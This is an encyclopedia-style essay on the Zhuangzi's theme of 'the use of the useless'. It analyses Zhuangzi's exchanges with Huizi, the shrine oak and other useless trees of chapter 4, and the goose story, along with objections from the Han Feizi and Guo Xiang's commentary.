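# Zhuangzi's useless tree and the use of the useless

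## Huizi's charge of uselessness and Zhuangzi's three answers

"The use of the useless" (*wuyong zhi yong*) is a theme of the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese book of stories, dialogues and arguments that later readers counted among the founding texts of Daoism. Its oldest parts probably date from the fourth century BCE. The phrase closes the book's fourth chapter and refers to the benefit of being useless. The accompanying stories are mostly about huge, gnarled trees that grow old because no carpenter can make anything out of them. The idea first comes up in an argument between Zhuangzi and his friend Huizi, a logician and government minister who thinks Zhuangzi's talk is useless. Three of their conversations are about this charge, and Zhuangzi answers it differently each time.

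### The two friends and the book

*The Complete Works of Zhuangzi* (Watson, 2013) traces the few known facts of Zhuangzi's life to a short notice by Sima Qian, a court historian who wrote around 100 BCE. According to Sima Qian, Zhuangzi's personal name was Zhou, he came from Meng, he once held a post in "the lacquer garden" there, and he lived in the time of King Hui of Liang (370–319 BCE). *Chuang-tzǔ* (Graham, 1981) adds from the same notice that he gave up the post for private life. Meng was probably in Song, a weak state whose people appear as simpletons in the literature of the period.

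Huizi, or Hui Shi, served the same King Hui, whose state was also called Wei. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Life of Hui Shi* collects the early stories about him. In one, he drafts a law code that wins wide praise until a rival dismisses it as too elaborate to put into practice. Huizi makes a similar complaint about Zhuangzi. According to the article, the friendship was probably only a narrative device, and the Huizi of the *Zhuangzi* is "a dull, pedestrian foil". This matters for judging the arguments, because Huizi sometimes concedes points that a good logician would have contested.

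The scholar Guo Xiang (d. 312 CE) cut the *Zhuangzi* from fifty-two chapters to the present thirty-three. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi*, he sorted them into Inner Chapters (1 to 7), Outer Chapters (8 to 22) and Miscellaneous Chapters (23 to 33). Tradition attributes the Inner Chapters to Zhuangzi, and Graham still accepted this. Valmisa (2024), in *The Philosophy of the Zhuangzi*, sides with a newer view, that the whole book is an anthology by many hands and nobody can say which parts, if any, go back to Zhuangzi. On that view, the Zhuangzi who argues with Huizi is a character, whoever wrote the dialogue. Two of the three exchanges about use are in chapter 1, and the third is in chapter 26, one of the Miscellaneous Chapters.

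Two words are central to these stories. *Yong*, the ordinary word for use, means both to use something and the usefulness of a thing, without specifying to whom it is useful. *Cai* means timber fit for building, and also the talent that fits a man for office. Its negative, *bucai*, describes both bad wood and incompetent people. So a story about a carpenter who rejects a tree is also about a ruler who rejects an official, or about a man who hopes the ruler will reject him.

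Others shared that hope. Graham describes a society that expected upper-class men to pursue a public career, and names Yang Zhu, who taught around 350 BCE, as the first spokesman for those who preferred not to. Yang Zhu argued on practical grounds that life matters more than the things that sustain it, and that pursuing riches and power can get a man killed. Graham sees some evidence that Zhuangzi once belonged to this school. Chapter 1 certainly presents careers with little enthusiasm. Well before Huizi appears, it compares the man with enough talent for one office to a quail that flutters about in the bushes and laughs at Peng, a bird so large that its wings look like clouds.

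### The gourd and the salve

Huizi says the king of Wei gave him the seeds of a giant gourd. He planted them, and they bore fruit big enough to hold five piculs in Watson's version, or a yard across in Kjellberg's translation, *Zhuangzi* (2001). He tried one as a water container, but it was too heavy to lift. He split it to make dippers, but the halves were too large to dip into anything. He admits the gourds were wonderfully big, but he found them useless, so he smashed them. Kjellberg notes that this king was Huizi's employer, and that Huizi means the story as a criticism of Zhuangzi, whose ideas he finds just as large and as hard to use.

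Zhuangzi answers that Huizi is clumsy at using big things, and tells a story. A family in Song had a salve that kept hands from chapping. For generations they had used it while bleaching silk in water, and had never made more than a few pieces of gold. A traveller offered them a hundred for the recipe, and they sold it. He took it to the king of Wu, who was having trouble with the neighbouring state of Yue and gave him a command. That winter he fought the men of Yue on the water with soldiers whose hands did not crack, beat them badly, and received a piece of the conquered land as a fief. The same salve that won him a fief had only helped the family bleach silk. Zhuangzi concludes that Huizi could have made his gourd into a float and drifted around the rivers and lakes, but never thought of it because his head is full of underbrush.

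The salve story is a good reply to Huizi's reasoning. Huizi had tried the gourd for storing water and for dipping it, and when both failed he concluded that it had no use at all. That does not follow, because how useful a thing is depends on what someone wants to do with it as well as on what it is like. Chapter 1 has just made the same point with a joke about a man of Song who took ceremonial hats to sell in Yue. Nothing was wrong with the hats, but the people there cut their hair short, tattooed their bodies and had no use for them. Valmisa concludes that using the gourd as a vessel was only ever a convention, and reads the underbrush in Huizi's head as the mass of such conventions, which keep him from looking at the gourd he actually has. She adds that by smashing it he destroyed every other use it might have had.

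Zhuangzi still accepts Huizi's test of usefulness. He argues that Huizi overlooked a use for the gourd, not that a gourd may go unused, which implies that Huizi would have been right to smash one unfit even for floating. A single example also cannot show that every unwieldy thing has a use. The salve is an odd parallel to the gourd, since silk bleachers had relied on it for generations. Their story shows that people can overlook a more profitable use for something they already use, but the profit is gold and land, a kind of success that chapter 1 elsewhere treats as small.

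Kjellberg also questions the value of the fief. Wu and Yue went to war in 510 BCE, and Wu was winning at first, but Yue recovered and destroyed Wu in 473, which probably meant execution for the traveller or his descendants. Readers in Zhuangzi's day knew this history, so they may have thought the bleachers, poor and out of the way in Song, were better off. This ironic reading would fit the book's suspicion of high office. But nothing in the dialogue hints at it, and Zhuangzi goes straight on to present the traveller as the man who knew how to use a big thing, so it would be rash to rely on it much.

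A better defence of the reply rests on the use Zhuangzi proposes. In Graham's version, he suggests that Huizi make his gourds into the big bottles that swimmers tie to their waists. Floating around the lakes on one of these yields no product and leads to no further end. If this counts as *yong*, the word has broadened, and Huizi's idea of use has begun to change without his noticing. The salve counts against this reading, though, because its use wins a fief, and the gourd still survives only because somebody has found a use for it.

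### The shu tree

Huizi replies that he has a big tree of the kind people call *shu*, which Graham translates as the tree-of-heaven. Its trunk is too knobbly for the carpenter's inked line, and its branches are too crooked for compass and square. Even if it stood beside the road, no carpenter would look at it twice. Huizi then states the criticism he has been implying since the gourd: "Your words, too, are big and useless". He adds that everyone turns away from them.

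Earlier in chapter 1, Jian Wu makes a similar complaint that another man's talk was big and had nothing to back it up. His friend retorts that the understanding can be blind and deaf, just as the body can. Zhuangzi instead accepts Huizi's comparison of his words to the tree and defends the tree, without accusing Huizi of such blindness or claiming that his words are useful.

Zhuangzi begins by comparing two animals. The weasel crouches and waits for its prey, then leaps east and west, high and low, until it lands in a trap or dies in a net. The yak is as big as a cloud but cannot catch a rat. The weasel's skill leads it to its death, while the yak is no worse off for lacking that skill. The chapter earlier compared Peng's wings to clouds, so the description of the yak also implicitly casts Huizi as the quail, judging something enormous by what a small creature can do.

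However, the weasel supports the argument about the tree less well than it seems to. Carpenters fell a straight tree because they want its wood, whereas the weasel, as Zhuangzi tells it, dies because of what it wants for itself. Similarly, a man in office may be ruined by a ruler who exploits his talents, or by his own ambition. A lack of talent protects him only from the ruler, since an incompetent man can be as ambitious as anyone.

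After discussing the animals, Zhuangzi gives Huizi advice. Huizi has a big tree and worries that it is useless. Zhuangzi asks why he doesn't plant it in Not-Even-Anything Village (Watson's translation), or in some other wide and empty country, where he could do nothing by its side and fall asleep under it. No axe will cut the tree's life short, Zhuangzi says, and nothing can trouble it if it has no use. He is making two separate claims, and the first is that the tree is safe.

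The claim about safety still concerns benefit, but the benefit now goes to the tree. Valmisa distinguishes being useful to others from being useful to oneself, and a twisted tree keeps its life because it offers nothing to a human user. *Reframing Disability Through Uselessness in the Zhuangzi*, an essay that reads these stories alongside modern disability studies, similarly quotes the philosopher David Wong as saying that the tree "is of supreme use to itself". Because *yong* does not specify a user, Zhuangzi can say this without changing the word. He probably has people in mind as well as trees. The closing lines have no stated subject in Chinese, and where Watson supplies "it", Graham translates "If you're no use at all, / Who'll come to bother you?"

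Huizi could object that useless things are not always safe, though he does not do so in the text. He has just told Zhuangzi that he smashed a gourd because it was useless. Uselessness removes one motive for destroying a thing, the wish to make something out of it, but leaves others, such as annoyance or the wish to clear the ground. That may be why Zhuangzi moves the tree. By the road, where Huizi imagined it, a bad tree can still get in somebody's way. In empty country it bothers nobody, so most of its safety comes from its location.

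The other claim is that Huizi can stop asking what the tree is for. Zhuangzi addresses Huizi's distress at owning something he cannot use, and suggests that he lie down under the tree. *Reframing Disability* notes that Zhuangzi proposes an alternative use, as he did with the gourd, but also asks Huizi himself to stop being useful for a while. Valmisa connects the passage's vocabulary of free and easy wandering, which also gives chapter 1 its title, with action that has no goal outside itself. One can object that providing shade for a nap is still a use. The objection has some force, but a man who lies down under a tree because he has nothing to do there did not choose it for its shade. He is no longer comparing it with anything, and he will not cut it down if he finds a better one.

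The second claim is an invitation, and it gives someone who needs timber to mend a roof no reason to accept. Zhuangzi himself argues for the value of small, prompt usefulness in a story from chapter 26 of the *Zhuangzi*. He is so poor that he goes to borrow grain from a marquis, who promises him three hundred pieces of gold once the taxes come in. Zhuangzi flushes with anger and tells him about a perch stranded in a carriage rut. The perch needed a dipperful of water, but Zhuangzi offered to divert a river to it later. The perch replied that by then he could look for it in the dried fish store.

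Huizi's original charge, however, was about Zhuangzi's words. A tree can stand alone in a field for centuries and still be a good tree. It is much less clear that words can still be good when everyone turns away from them, since people usually speak to be heard. Zhuangzi's answer can at most persuade a listener to stay with his sayings for a time without asking what they are good for, but it cannot show that they have any merit.

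### The ground underfoot

The exchange in chapter 26, which the German philosopher Martin Heidegger borrowed in the twentieth century, is by far the shortest. Scholars disagree about how to classify it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Zhuangzi (Chuang-Tzu, 369—298 B.C.E.)* follows Liu Xiaogan, who attributes the whole chapter to a school of Zhuangzi's followers. Graham regards this part of the book as a mixed collection of fragments. He prints the exchange among passages related to the Inner Chapters, because the advantages of uselessness are a theme in both.

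Huizi says that Zhuangzi's words are useless. Zhuangzi replies that a man has to understand the useless before anyone can talk to him about the useful. The earth is vast, he says, but a man uses only the ground his feet cover. He asks whether that ground would still be useful to the man if someone dug away all the rest, down to the Yellow Springs, the underworld. Huizi says that it would not. Zhuangzi concludes that the useless obviously has its use.

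This is the best argument of the three. Zhuangzi starts from Huizi's own standard, under which only the ground beneath the feet counts as useful, and gets Huizi to draw the conclusion himself. He does not have to invent a new purpose, as he did for the gourd, because the unused earth turns out to be necessary for the original one. He also does not have to claim that the earth benefits from being left alone.

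Even so, Huizi gives in too quickly. He could have answered that the surrounding earth was never useless. Without it, a column of soil only as wide as a man's feet and as deep as the underworld would crumble. The man may also step onto that earth in a moment, so it is useful to him in the way that stored grain is useful to a household that isn't eating it today. On this view, Zhuangzi has shown only that Huizi measured what a man uses too narrowly, by counting just the ground his feet touch at this moment, and the paradox disappears with a better measure.

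The objection is right about the paradox. If "useless" means "serving no purpose at all", the surrounding ground is not useless. If it means "not in use just now", it is unsurprising that the ground has a use. The argument seems mysterious because it shifts from one sense to the other.

The argument keeps some force even without the mystery. The man needs almost no single clod in the field, because he will never tread on it and the column would hold without it. But someone who judged every clod this way, and carted off each one he didn't need, would leave him standing on a pillar. The ground also differs from a store of grain, since a household knows what the grain is for and roughly how much it will eat. Which patches of ground a walker needs depends on where he decides to go, so nobody can reduce the field in advance to the part that will prove useful. This tells against Huizi's habit of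 judging gourds, trees and sayings one at a time. The objection relies only on ordinary usefulness, but it considers more things together than Huizi was willing to.

The argument proves less than Zhuangzi wants. Some used things depend on unused ones, but it does not follow that any particular unused thing is needed in this way. For the thought experiment to defend his words, useful talk would have to depend on them roughly as the foothold depends on the field around it. His opening remark suggests that he believes this, but he does not support it. A sympathetic reader might say that a man who only ever asks how to dip water or square a beam needs to hear, now and then, from someone who asks what else a gourd or a tree could be. That is plausible, but it makes Zhuangzi's talk useful in the ordinary sense, as a kind of training, and Huizi could accept it without changing his beliefs about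 use.

### How the three answers differ

The answers do not form one doctrine, and two of them conflict. The lesson of the gourd is that Huizi should look harder for uses, but the shu tree survives only as long as nobody does. Someone who had learned the lesson of the salve would see firewood in the knotted trunk and cut the tree down. If uselessness is always relative to a purpose, it gives the tree little protection, because a stranger may always arrive with a new purpose, as the traveller did in Song.

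The argument about the ground underfoot avoids this clash, but it protects the unused earth only for the sake of the man standing in the middle. It gives him a reason to keep that earth even if no one ever finds a use for it, but without him there is no reason to keep it. The tree is different, since a long life is presumably good for the tree whether or not anyone naps beneath it. Chapter 4 develops this point in the story of the shrine oak. Of everything Zhuangzi says to Huizi, only the advice to lie down in the shade drops the question of what a thing is for, and he offers that advice without an argument.

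## The shrine oak and the other trees of chapter 4

Chapter 4 of the *Zhuangzi* is titled *Renjian shi*, which Watson translates as "In the World of Men". Its first half is about how to survive working for a dangerous ruler, and most of its second half is about useless trees and people. Zou (2022), in *Zhuangzi's Ethics*, divides the stories into three on how to be useful and then four on the use of the useless, with a madman's song at the end. The first three stories help explain why anyone would want to be useless.

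In the first story Yan Hui, the favourite disciple of Confucius, plans to go to the state of Wei and reform its young ruler, who is careless with his people's lives. Confucius tells him that he will probably get himself executed. He mentions two ancient ministers, Guan Longfeng and Prince Bi Gan, who comforted the common people and opposed their kings. The kings used this scrupulous conduct to trap them. In the second story, an envoy receives his orders in the morning and is gulping ice water by evening. He expects to be punished if he fails and to fall ill from the strain if he succeeds. In the third, the new tutor of a vicious crown prince hears about a praying mantis that waved its arms at an oncoming carriage because it thought so highly of its talents. The word for talent here is *cai*, which a carpenter's apprentice applies to a tree a few lines later.

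### Carpenter Shi's dream

On his way to the state of Qi, Carpenter Shi passes an oak at a village shrine that is broad enough to shelter several thousand oxen. Its lowest branches are eighty feet up, and a dozen or so of them are big enough to make into boats. So many people have come to see it that the place looks like a fair, but Shi walks past without a glance. His apprentice stares for a long time, then runs after him and says that he has never seen such beautiful timber since he first took up his axe. Shi tells him to forget it. Boats made of that wood would sink, coffins would rot and containers would break. Doors would sweat sap, and worms would eat the posts. He says that nobody can use the tree for anything, and that is how it got to be so old.

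The apprentice seems to appreciate the tree better than his master does, but Kwong (2023), in *The Performed Dao*, points out that he makes the same mistake, because he admires the oak as timber. Kwong says the same of the sightseers, who perhaps came to thank a sacred tree or to ask it for luck. This is less convincing, because in the story they only look at the tree, which is hardly treating it as a tool.

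After Shi gets home, the oak appears to him in a dream and asks whether he is comparing it with useful trees, like the pear and the orange. When their fruit is ripe, it says, people tear it off, break the big limbs and yank the small ones around. Their usefulness makes them miserable, and they die before completing their natural span (*tiannian*), the years that Heaven gives a living thing. The oak says it has been trying for a long time to be of no use, and nearly died, but has finally succeeded. "This is of great use to me", it says, and asks whether it could have grown so large if it had been useful.

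Fruit trees are an awkward example of usefulness leading to an early death. A carpenter has to kill a tree to use it, but the owner of a pear tree has a reason to protect it for as long as it bears fruit. The oak's complaint about rough treatment is therefore stronger than its claim about early death. The oak also says that the fruit trees bring their troubles on themselves, although a pear tree cannot decide to stop bearing pears. The remark makes more sense as a warning to a man who could have hidden his abilities.

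### Use to whom?

The oak seems to contradict itself when it says that being of no use is of great use. The usual solution is to distinguish two senses of *yong*. Kwong sets this out, following Wim De Reu's approach to paradoxes in the book. In the phrase *wuyong zhi yong*, the first *yong* is usefulness in the ordinary sense, which depends on whether people can use a thing. The second depends on the thing's own life and whether it can complete its natural span. The phrase is then not a contradiction, because it means that what ordinary people think useless is useful to the thing itself.

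The oak's words support this, because it says its uselessness is of great use "to me". They may even make the second sense unnecessary, since *yong* doesn't specify a user, and the same bad wood can be useless to carpenters and useful to the oak. Kwong accepts that De Reu's approach works for the oak, but thinks it covers only half of the matter, because in a later chapter a goose is killed for being useless.

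Once the paradox is gone, the oak's claim that bad wood has kept it alive only repeats what Shi told his apprentice before the dream. According to Kwong, Shi's failing was that he did not see the tree's long life as valuable. He mentioned its age only to explain why such a big tree was still standing. The dream therefore gives him a different way of valuing what he already knew.

The oak's second argument does not depend on long life. It says that it and Shi are both things, and asks what business one thing has treating another this way. The Chinese uses *wu*, the word for thing, as a verb, so Shi is literally "thinging" the tree. Watson translates this as condemning and Kwong as objectifying. James Legge's nineteenth-century version, which accompanies the Chinese text in the Chinese Text Project's *人间世*, has one thing passing judgment on another. Shi had called the oak *san mu*, worthless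 wood, so it then calls him *san ren*, a worthless man close to death, and asks how such a man could know about worthless wood.

Kwong reads the speech as an attack on instrumental thinking, the habit of judging things only as means to an end. On this reading, Shi should respect the tree as a subject with its own life to live. In the speech itself, though, the oak lowers the carpenter to the level of a thing rather than raising itself to the level of a person.

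It also doesn't follow that one thing cannot judge another. Shi knows timber, and the oak never disputes anything on his list. His mistake is to conclude that the tree is worthless because its timber is bad, much as Huizi did with his gourd. The argument also counts against the oak, which has just said that the fruit trees bring their suffering on themselves and called the carpenter worthless. Perhaps the oak is deliberately judging Shi as he judged it.

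### The apprentice's objection

When Shi wakes up and describes his dream, the apprentice asks what the tree is doing at the shrine if it is so intent on being useless. Watson explains in a note that the altar of the soil always stood in a grove of beautiful trees, so the oak served a purpose by making the place feel sacred. In Legge's version, the oak is itself the altar, which also makes it useful to the village.

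Shi hushes him and says the tree is only resting there. Translators disagree about his next sentence, 不为社者，且几有翦乎 (*bu wei she zhe, qie ji you jian hu*), which very literally means roughly "not being a shrine tree, then near to being cut?" The last word marks it as a question but does not show whether Shi expects a yes or a no.

In Watson's translation, Shi thinks the oak would survive even if it weren't at the shrine. He asks, "do you suppose it would be cut down?" Legge reads the line the same way, and his carpenter asks whether the tree would be in any danger. In Kwong's translation, Shi thinks the shrine protects the oak. If it were not a shrine tree, he asks, "how could it not be cut down?" Herbert Giles, another early translator, also has the shrine save the tree.

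If Watson is right, the oak's bad wood is enough to protect it, and it merely happens to stand at a shrine. If Kwong is right, the oak also owes its life to the shrine, and it gave uselessness too much credit when it spoke in the dream. As with the shu tree, bad wood deters only people who want timber. Kwong nevertheless sums up the tree stories as showing that uselessness puts other people off and so leads to a long life, though his own translation of this line suggests that uselessness was not enough.

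The grammar allows either reading, but the conversation favours the second. The apprentice has asked why a tree that wants to be useless is standing at a shrine. Shi answers this question if he means that people would otherwise cut the tree down, but not if he means that it would be safe anyway. The oak has also admitted that it nearly died before it became useless, so it was not always safe. The best evidence for Watson's reading is that Shi first explained the tree's age by its wood alone, but he said that before the dream and may have changed his mind.

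On this reading, the oak survives because its wood is bad and because it serves the village as a shrine. A shrine tree is useful just by standing there. So is a shade tree, and this oak could shelter several thousand oxen. A builder can't use a tree's timber until someone has felled it. The oak is therefore protected because it is unfit for the uses that would kill it and has a use that requires it alive. This is easier to defend than the claim that uselessness protects, though less surprising.

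It also connects the oak with the first half of the chapter. Shi ends his reply by saying that praising the tree in terms of *yi* would miss the point. Watson translates *yi* as "conventional standards", and Kwong as the fulfilment of responsibility. Earlier in the chapter, *yi* is a subject's duty to serve his ruler, and Confucius tells the frightened envoy that nobody can escape it anywhere between heaven and earth. The oak fills a public position, but not out of duty. Confucius gives Yan Hui rather similar advice about the tyrant of Wei. Yan Hui may play in the man's bird cage so long as fame does not move him, and should sing if the ruler listens and keep still if he does not. If the parallel holds, the oak is a model for someone who takes a harmless post and wants nothing from it, as much as for someone who refuses office.

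### Ziqi's tree, Jingshi and Crippled Shu

In the next story, a man called Ziqi finds an enormous tree on the Hill of Shang. A thousand teams of horses could shelter under it, and he assumes it must have some extraordinary use. Then he sees that the branches are too twisted for beams and the trunk too rotten for coffins. He licks a leaf, and it blisters his mouth. The smell can make a man drunk for three days. This tree is better protected than the oak because it also repels people who want something other than timber.

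In Watson's version, Ziqi concludes that the Holy Man makes use of this same unusableness. The Chinese does not contain the word *yong* ("use") here, and says only that the holy or spirit-like man is in this way *bucai*, no good as timber. In Legge's version, such men acknowledge the tree's worthlessness but do not use it for anything. Watson's wording turns uselessness into a technique, which raises a problem for the oak too. If the oak spent years trying to become useless so that it would live longer, it treated uselessness as a means to an end. Kwong blames the carpenter for the same kind of thinking, except that the oak does it for its own benefit.

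The text then describes Jingshi, a district of Song where catalpas, cypresses and mulberries grow well but never reach old age. People cut the thinnest for monkey perches and thicker ones for the ridgepoles of tall roofs. Nobles and rich merchants take those seven or eight spans around for coffin boards. Growing larger therefore doesn't protect a useful tree, because people want it at every size.

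The same passage mentions sacrifices to the god of the Yellow River. Shamans would not offer him oxen with white foreheads, pigs with turned-up snouts or men with piles, and considered all of them unlucky. The Holy Man considers them very lucky. Their traits spare them from sacrifice but not necessarily from other uses, since people can still make an ox with a white forehead pull a plough or slaughter it for beef.

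Crippled Shu's chin is down in his navel, and his shoulders are higher than his head. When the authorities call up troops, he stands in the crowd and waves goodbye. When they gather a big work party, they pass him over as a chronic invalid, and when they give grain to the sick, he gets three large measures and ten bundles of firewood. He supports himself by sewing and washing, and he earns enough by winnowing grain to feed ten people. He is useless only to the state, which cannot send him to war or put him to forced labour. Some of his comfort also depends on the state's rules, since a harsher government might still excuse him from the army but give him no grain.

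The story ends with the remark that if a man with a crippled body can live out his years, he would be even better off with "crippled virtue". The text does not explain this phrase, but the story of Bi Gan suggests a possible meaning. Everyone could see that Bi Gan was a good minister, and his king used his goodness to trap him. A man whose virtue looked crippled by ordinary standards would be harder to trap that way.

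### The madman's song

At the end of the chapter Jie Yu, the madman of Chu, wanders past Confucius's gate and sings to him. Watson notes that the episode adapts one in the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings. The madman sings that the sage succeeds when the world has the Way and survives when it does not, and that in times like these it is enough to escape punishment. He tells Confucius to stop teaching people virtue. According to the closing lines, people cut down the cinnamon tree because they can eat it and hack at the lacquer tree because they can use it. Everyone knows the use of the useful, the passage concludes, but "nobody knows the use of the useless".

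Watson gives these last lines to the madman, whereas the Chinese Text Project prints them as a separate paragraph. As part of the madman's song, they are advice for bad times, because he accepts that a sage can succeed under good government. On their own, the lines recommend uselessness without limiting this advice to bad times.

Zou argues that Zhuangzi recommends neither public life nor withdrawal by itself, and that each group of stories completes the other. Some people are useless from birth and benefit from it, but most hold positions that require them to be useful, which they can neither escape nor decently try to escape. The envoy with the ice water is in this second group because he has orders from the king.

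## The goose that was killed, and early objections and commentary

Chapter 20 of the *Zhuangzi*, "The Mountain Tree", is one of the Outer Chapters. It opens with Zhuangzi walking in the mountains, where he sees a huge, leafy tree. A woodcutter who has stopped beside it says he isn't cutting it down because he couldn't use it for anything. Zhuangzi remarks that the tree will live out its natural span because it is *bucai*, no good as timber. That night he stays with an old friend, who is delighted to see him and orders a goose killed for dinner. The friend's son asks whether to kill the goose that can cackle or the one that can't, and the friend tells him to kill the one that can't.

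The next day the disciples point out that being *bucai* kept the tree alive but got the goose killed, and they ask Zhuangzi what position he would take.

### Why the goose died

The goose is a counterexample to any general rule that uselessness protects. But it is a little odd that the disciples call it useless, since the host could use it as dinner. Either bird would have provided meat, and he spared the one that was also useful alive, presumably because a noisy goose gives warning of strangers. The woodcutter, by contrast, had no use for the mountain tree even as timber. A thing is in most danger when somebody can use it dead but not alive, as with the silent goose. The shrine oak was in the opposite position, since it was useful alive but useless as timber.

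One could defend the rule by saying that the goose was useful because it was edible, and that a thing of no use to anyone would be safe. But Huizi smashed his gourd because he found it useless, which is evidence against this. The revised rule is also no help as advice, because a goose can't stop being edible and a man can't know every purpose that other people may one day have for him. The goose's fate also depended on circumstances it couldn't control, since cackling would not have saved it if the host had owned only one goose, and both geese would have lived at least another night if Zhuangzi had slept somewhere else.

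Kwong also considers replying that cackling is not a kind of usefulness, or that death is no loss to the goose, but rejects both replies because the disciples clearly think the case defeats Zhuangzi. The host's choice is a better reason to reject the first, since he counts cackling in the bird's favour. The disciples' reaction proves little about the second, because they could be wrong about death.

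### Zhuangzi's answer

Zhuangzi laughs and says he would probably stand halfway between *cai* and *bucai*, worth and worthlessness. Then he takes it back, saying that this position looks right but isn't, and that a man who took it would not escape trouble. He doesn't explain why, but a possible reason appears in chapter 4, where the middling trees of Jingshi were no safer than the rest. Similarly, a goose that cackles feebly is safe beside a silent one but not beside a loud one. Kwong gives a different reason, that halfway is just a third fixed position.

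Zhuangzi would rather climb onto the Way and its Virtue (the power that comes from the Way) and go drifting. In Watson's translation, the drifter is "now a dragon, now a snake", shifts with the times and never holds to one course. In ordinary life, by contrast, Zhuangzi says that things come together only to part, and people scheme against the wise and swindle the stupid. This applies the disciples' dilemma to human beings, since ability attracts one kind of harm and the lack of it another. He tells the disciples that they can count only on the realm of the Way and its Virtue.

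Part of the answer recalls the shrine oak, which asked what business one thing had "thinging" another. In Watson's version, the drifter treats things as things but doesn't let them treat him as one. Kwong takes the line to mean that he lives in harmony with others and does not objectify them. This reading is hard to reconcile with the first half of the line, where he treats things as things.

The answer has limits as advice. It applies only to people, since a goose can't choose when to cackle. A man who knows when to show his abilities and when to hide them will probably do better than one who always hides them. But he would have to guess what the people who could harm him want, and Zhuangzi has just said that nothing in human affairs is reliable.

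Zhuangzi may not be offering a way to stay alive. The drifter escapes *lei*, which Watson translates as "trouble" and Kwong as "burden". If Kwong's translation is better, Zhuangzi responded to the disciples' question about how to avoid the goose's death by telling them how to live without being weighed down.

### A planned contradiction or a later correction?

Kwong argues that the *Zhuangzi* deliberately contradicts its own doctrine. "The use of the useless" first shocks readers who take ordinary usefulness for granted. Some of them then adopt it as a new fixed belief, and the goose shocks them again. Kwong calls this a "paradox over paradox". A single shock would only replace one belief with another, but a second makes readers suspect that more will follow, which discourages them from settling on any view. Kwong expresses this as the difference between lodging and residing. Zhuangzi passes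 through the mountain and spends a night at his friend's house, and he treats the praise of uselessness the same way, as a temporary stop. On this reading, he laughs because he expected the question.

The story supports some of this. It begins by restating the old doctrine in much the same words that chapter 4 uses about the oak, and then the goose is killed on the same day. Whoever wrote it clearly meant readers to share the disciples' surprise.

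A later writer who knew the tree stories and noticed that they claimed too much may have written the goose story to correct them. This is a simpler explanation than that whoever wrote about the shrine oak intended a later story to overturn it, and it fits the view that the book is an anthology. It also fits the rest of chapter 20, where a man tells Confucius about a bird called Listless that is never the first to advance or the last to retreat. The bird eats leftovers and escapes disaster by taking roughly the middle position that Zhuangzi rejected earlier in the chapter. The same speaker adds that people fell the straight tree first, without acknowledging that the goose was killed for being useless.

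Kwong could count these passages as further contradictions meant to keep readers moving. But then any inconsistency in the book would support the theory, even one an editor created by putting unrelated stories side by side. Zhuangzi's last line is also awkward for Kwong, who concludes that Zhuangzi is nowhere and everywhere. The "realm" Zhuangzi recommends is *xiang*, a village or home district, the same word as in the Not-Even-Anything Village where Huizi was to plant his tree. So Zhuangzi does name somewhere to stay, though it isn't a physical place. Kwong's account works better as a description of how the finished book affects readers than as an explanation of why its authors wrote it.

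A nearly identical version of the story appears in the *Lüshi chunqiu*, an encyclopedic work compiled for Lü Buwei, the chief minister of Qin, in about 239 BCE. The story was therefore circulating by then, though this doesn't settle which book had it first. The *Lüshi chunqiu* places it beside similar stories. Robbers kill the scholar Niu Que because they realise he is an eminent man who could report them, while a boatman hits the famous strongman Meng Ben on the head because he doesn't know who he is. Neither being well known nor being unknown keeps a man safe. The chapter concludes that a gentleman should rely on what is in his own power, since he can't be sure how others will treat him. These compilers, at least, saw the goose as evidence that the world is unpredictable, and they showed no sign of worrying about a paradox.

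### The case against recluses

The *Han Feizi*, a work of political theory named after Han Fei (d. 233 BCE), takes the ruler's side. It belongs to the tradition that later scholars called Legalist, which relied on laws, rewards and punishments to make subjects useful. In a story in chapter 32, a man of Song called Qu Gu visits Tian Zhong, a recluse in Qi who is proud of depending on nobody for his food, and offers him a solid gourd as hard as stone. Tian Zhong replies that people value gourds because they hold things. He can't split this one to make a container or a ladle, so he has no use for it. Qu Gu agrees and says he will throw it away. Then he tells Tian Zhong that a man who lives off nobody but does his country no good is as useless as the gourd.

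It isn't clear that the author had Zhuangzi in mind, but the story rules out Zhuangzi's answer to Huizi. Huizi's hollow gourd would float, but a solid one as heavy as stone probably wouldn't, and the recluse rejects the gourd before he learns that it stands for him. The recluse could still reply that a gourd exists to be a container only because people want containers, and that nobody has shown that a man exists for the state.

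In chapter 34, a ruler acts on the same reasoning. Taigong Wang, the newly appointed lord of Qi, hears of two brothers who serve no king, befriend no lord, and live on their own crops and well water. He has them executed. The Duke of Zhou sends an urgent message to ask why he killed two worthy men. Taigong replies that he governs with rewards and punishments, and that neither would work on men who want nothing from him. He compares them to a horse that looks magnificent but won't go when its driver urges it on or stop when he pulls the reins.

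The story of Taigong and the brothers is a legend about events some eight centuries before Han Fei, so it is poor evidence of how rulers treated recluses. But it is a stronger objection to the tree stories than the goose story is. The host had the goose killed for dinner, whereas Taigong kills the brothers because he can't use them. Crippled Shu, whom the authorities fed, was unable to serve, but the brothers were able to and refused, which a ruler may see as defiance. Distinguishing usefulness to the state from usefulness to oneself doesn't protect them, because Taigong understands the distinction and kills them for insisting on it.

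The *Han Feizi* applies a similar test to words. In a passage that Stanford University's *8. HÁN FĒIZĬ 韓非子* reproduces in Chinese, every household owns the laws of Guan Zhong and of Shang Yang, a founder of the Legalist tradition, yet the country grows poorer because many people talk about ploughing and few do it. Families also own books on war while the army gets weaker. A wise ruler therefore uses people's strength, ignores their talk, rewards achievement and forbids what is useless. Huizi makes the same complaint about Zhuangzi's words, but here the state would enforce it. The test would also condemn much that Huizi might want to keep, including his own logic. The passage makes a reasonable case that a country needs people who plough, but it doesn't show that talk is worthless once enough people do.

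### Guo Xiang makes room for usefulness

Guo Xiang, the book's editor and an official under the Jin dynasty, wrote the most influential commentary on it. His notes allow for a useful life. He comments on the gourd passage that each thing has something that suits it, and can be free anywhere if it gets it. He writes of the shu tree that large and small things are equally open to harm when they exceed their limits, and that all are free when their use has its proper place.

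Guo Xiang's note turns the passage into advice about finding the right use. This fits the gourd well, because Zhuangzi did propose a suitable use for it, but it fits the shu tree less well, because Zhuangzi moved that tree to empty country so that nobody would use it. On Guo's principle, a capable official in the right post is as free as a recluse under a tree, and the quail that laughs at the giant bird Peng is as free as Peng, provided that it keeps to its bushes. On this reading, the man with enough talent for one office is no longer an object of mockery in chapter 1.

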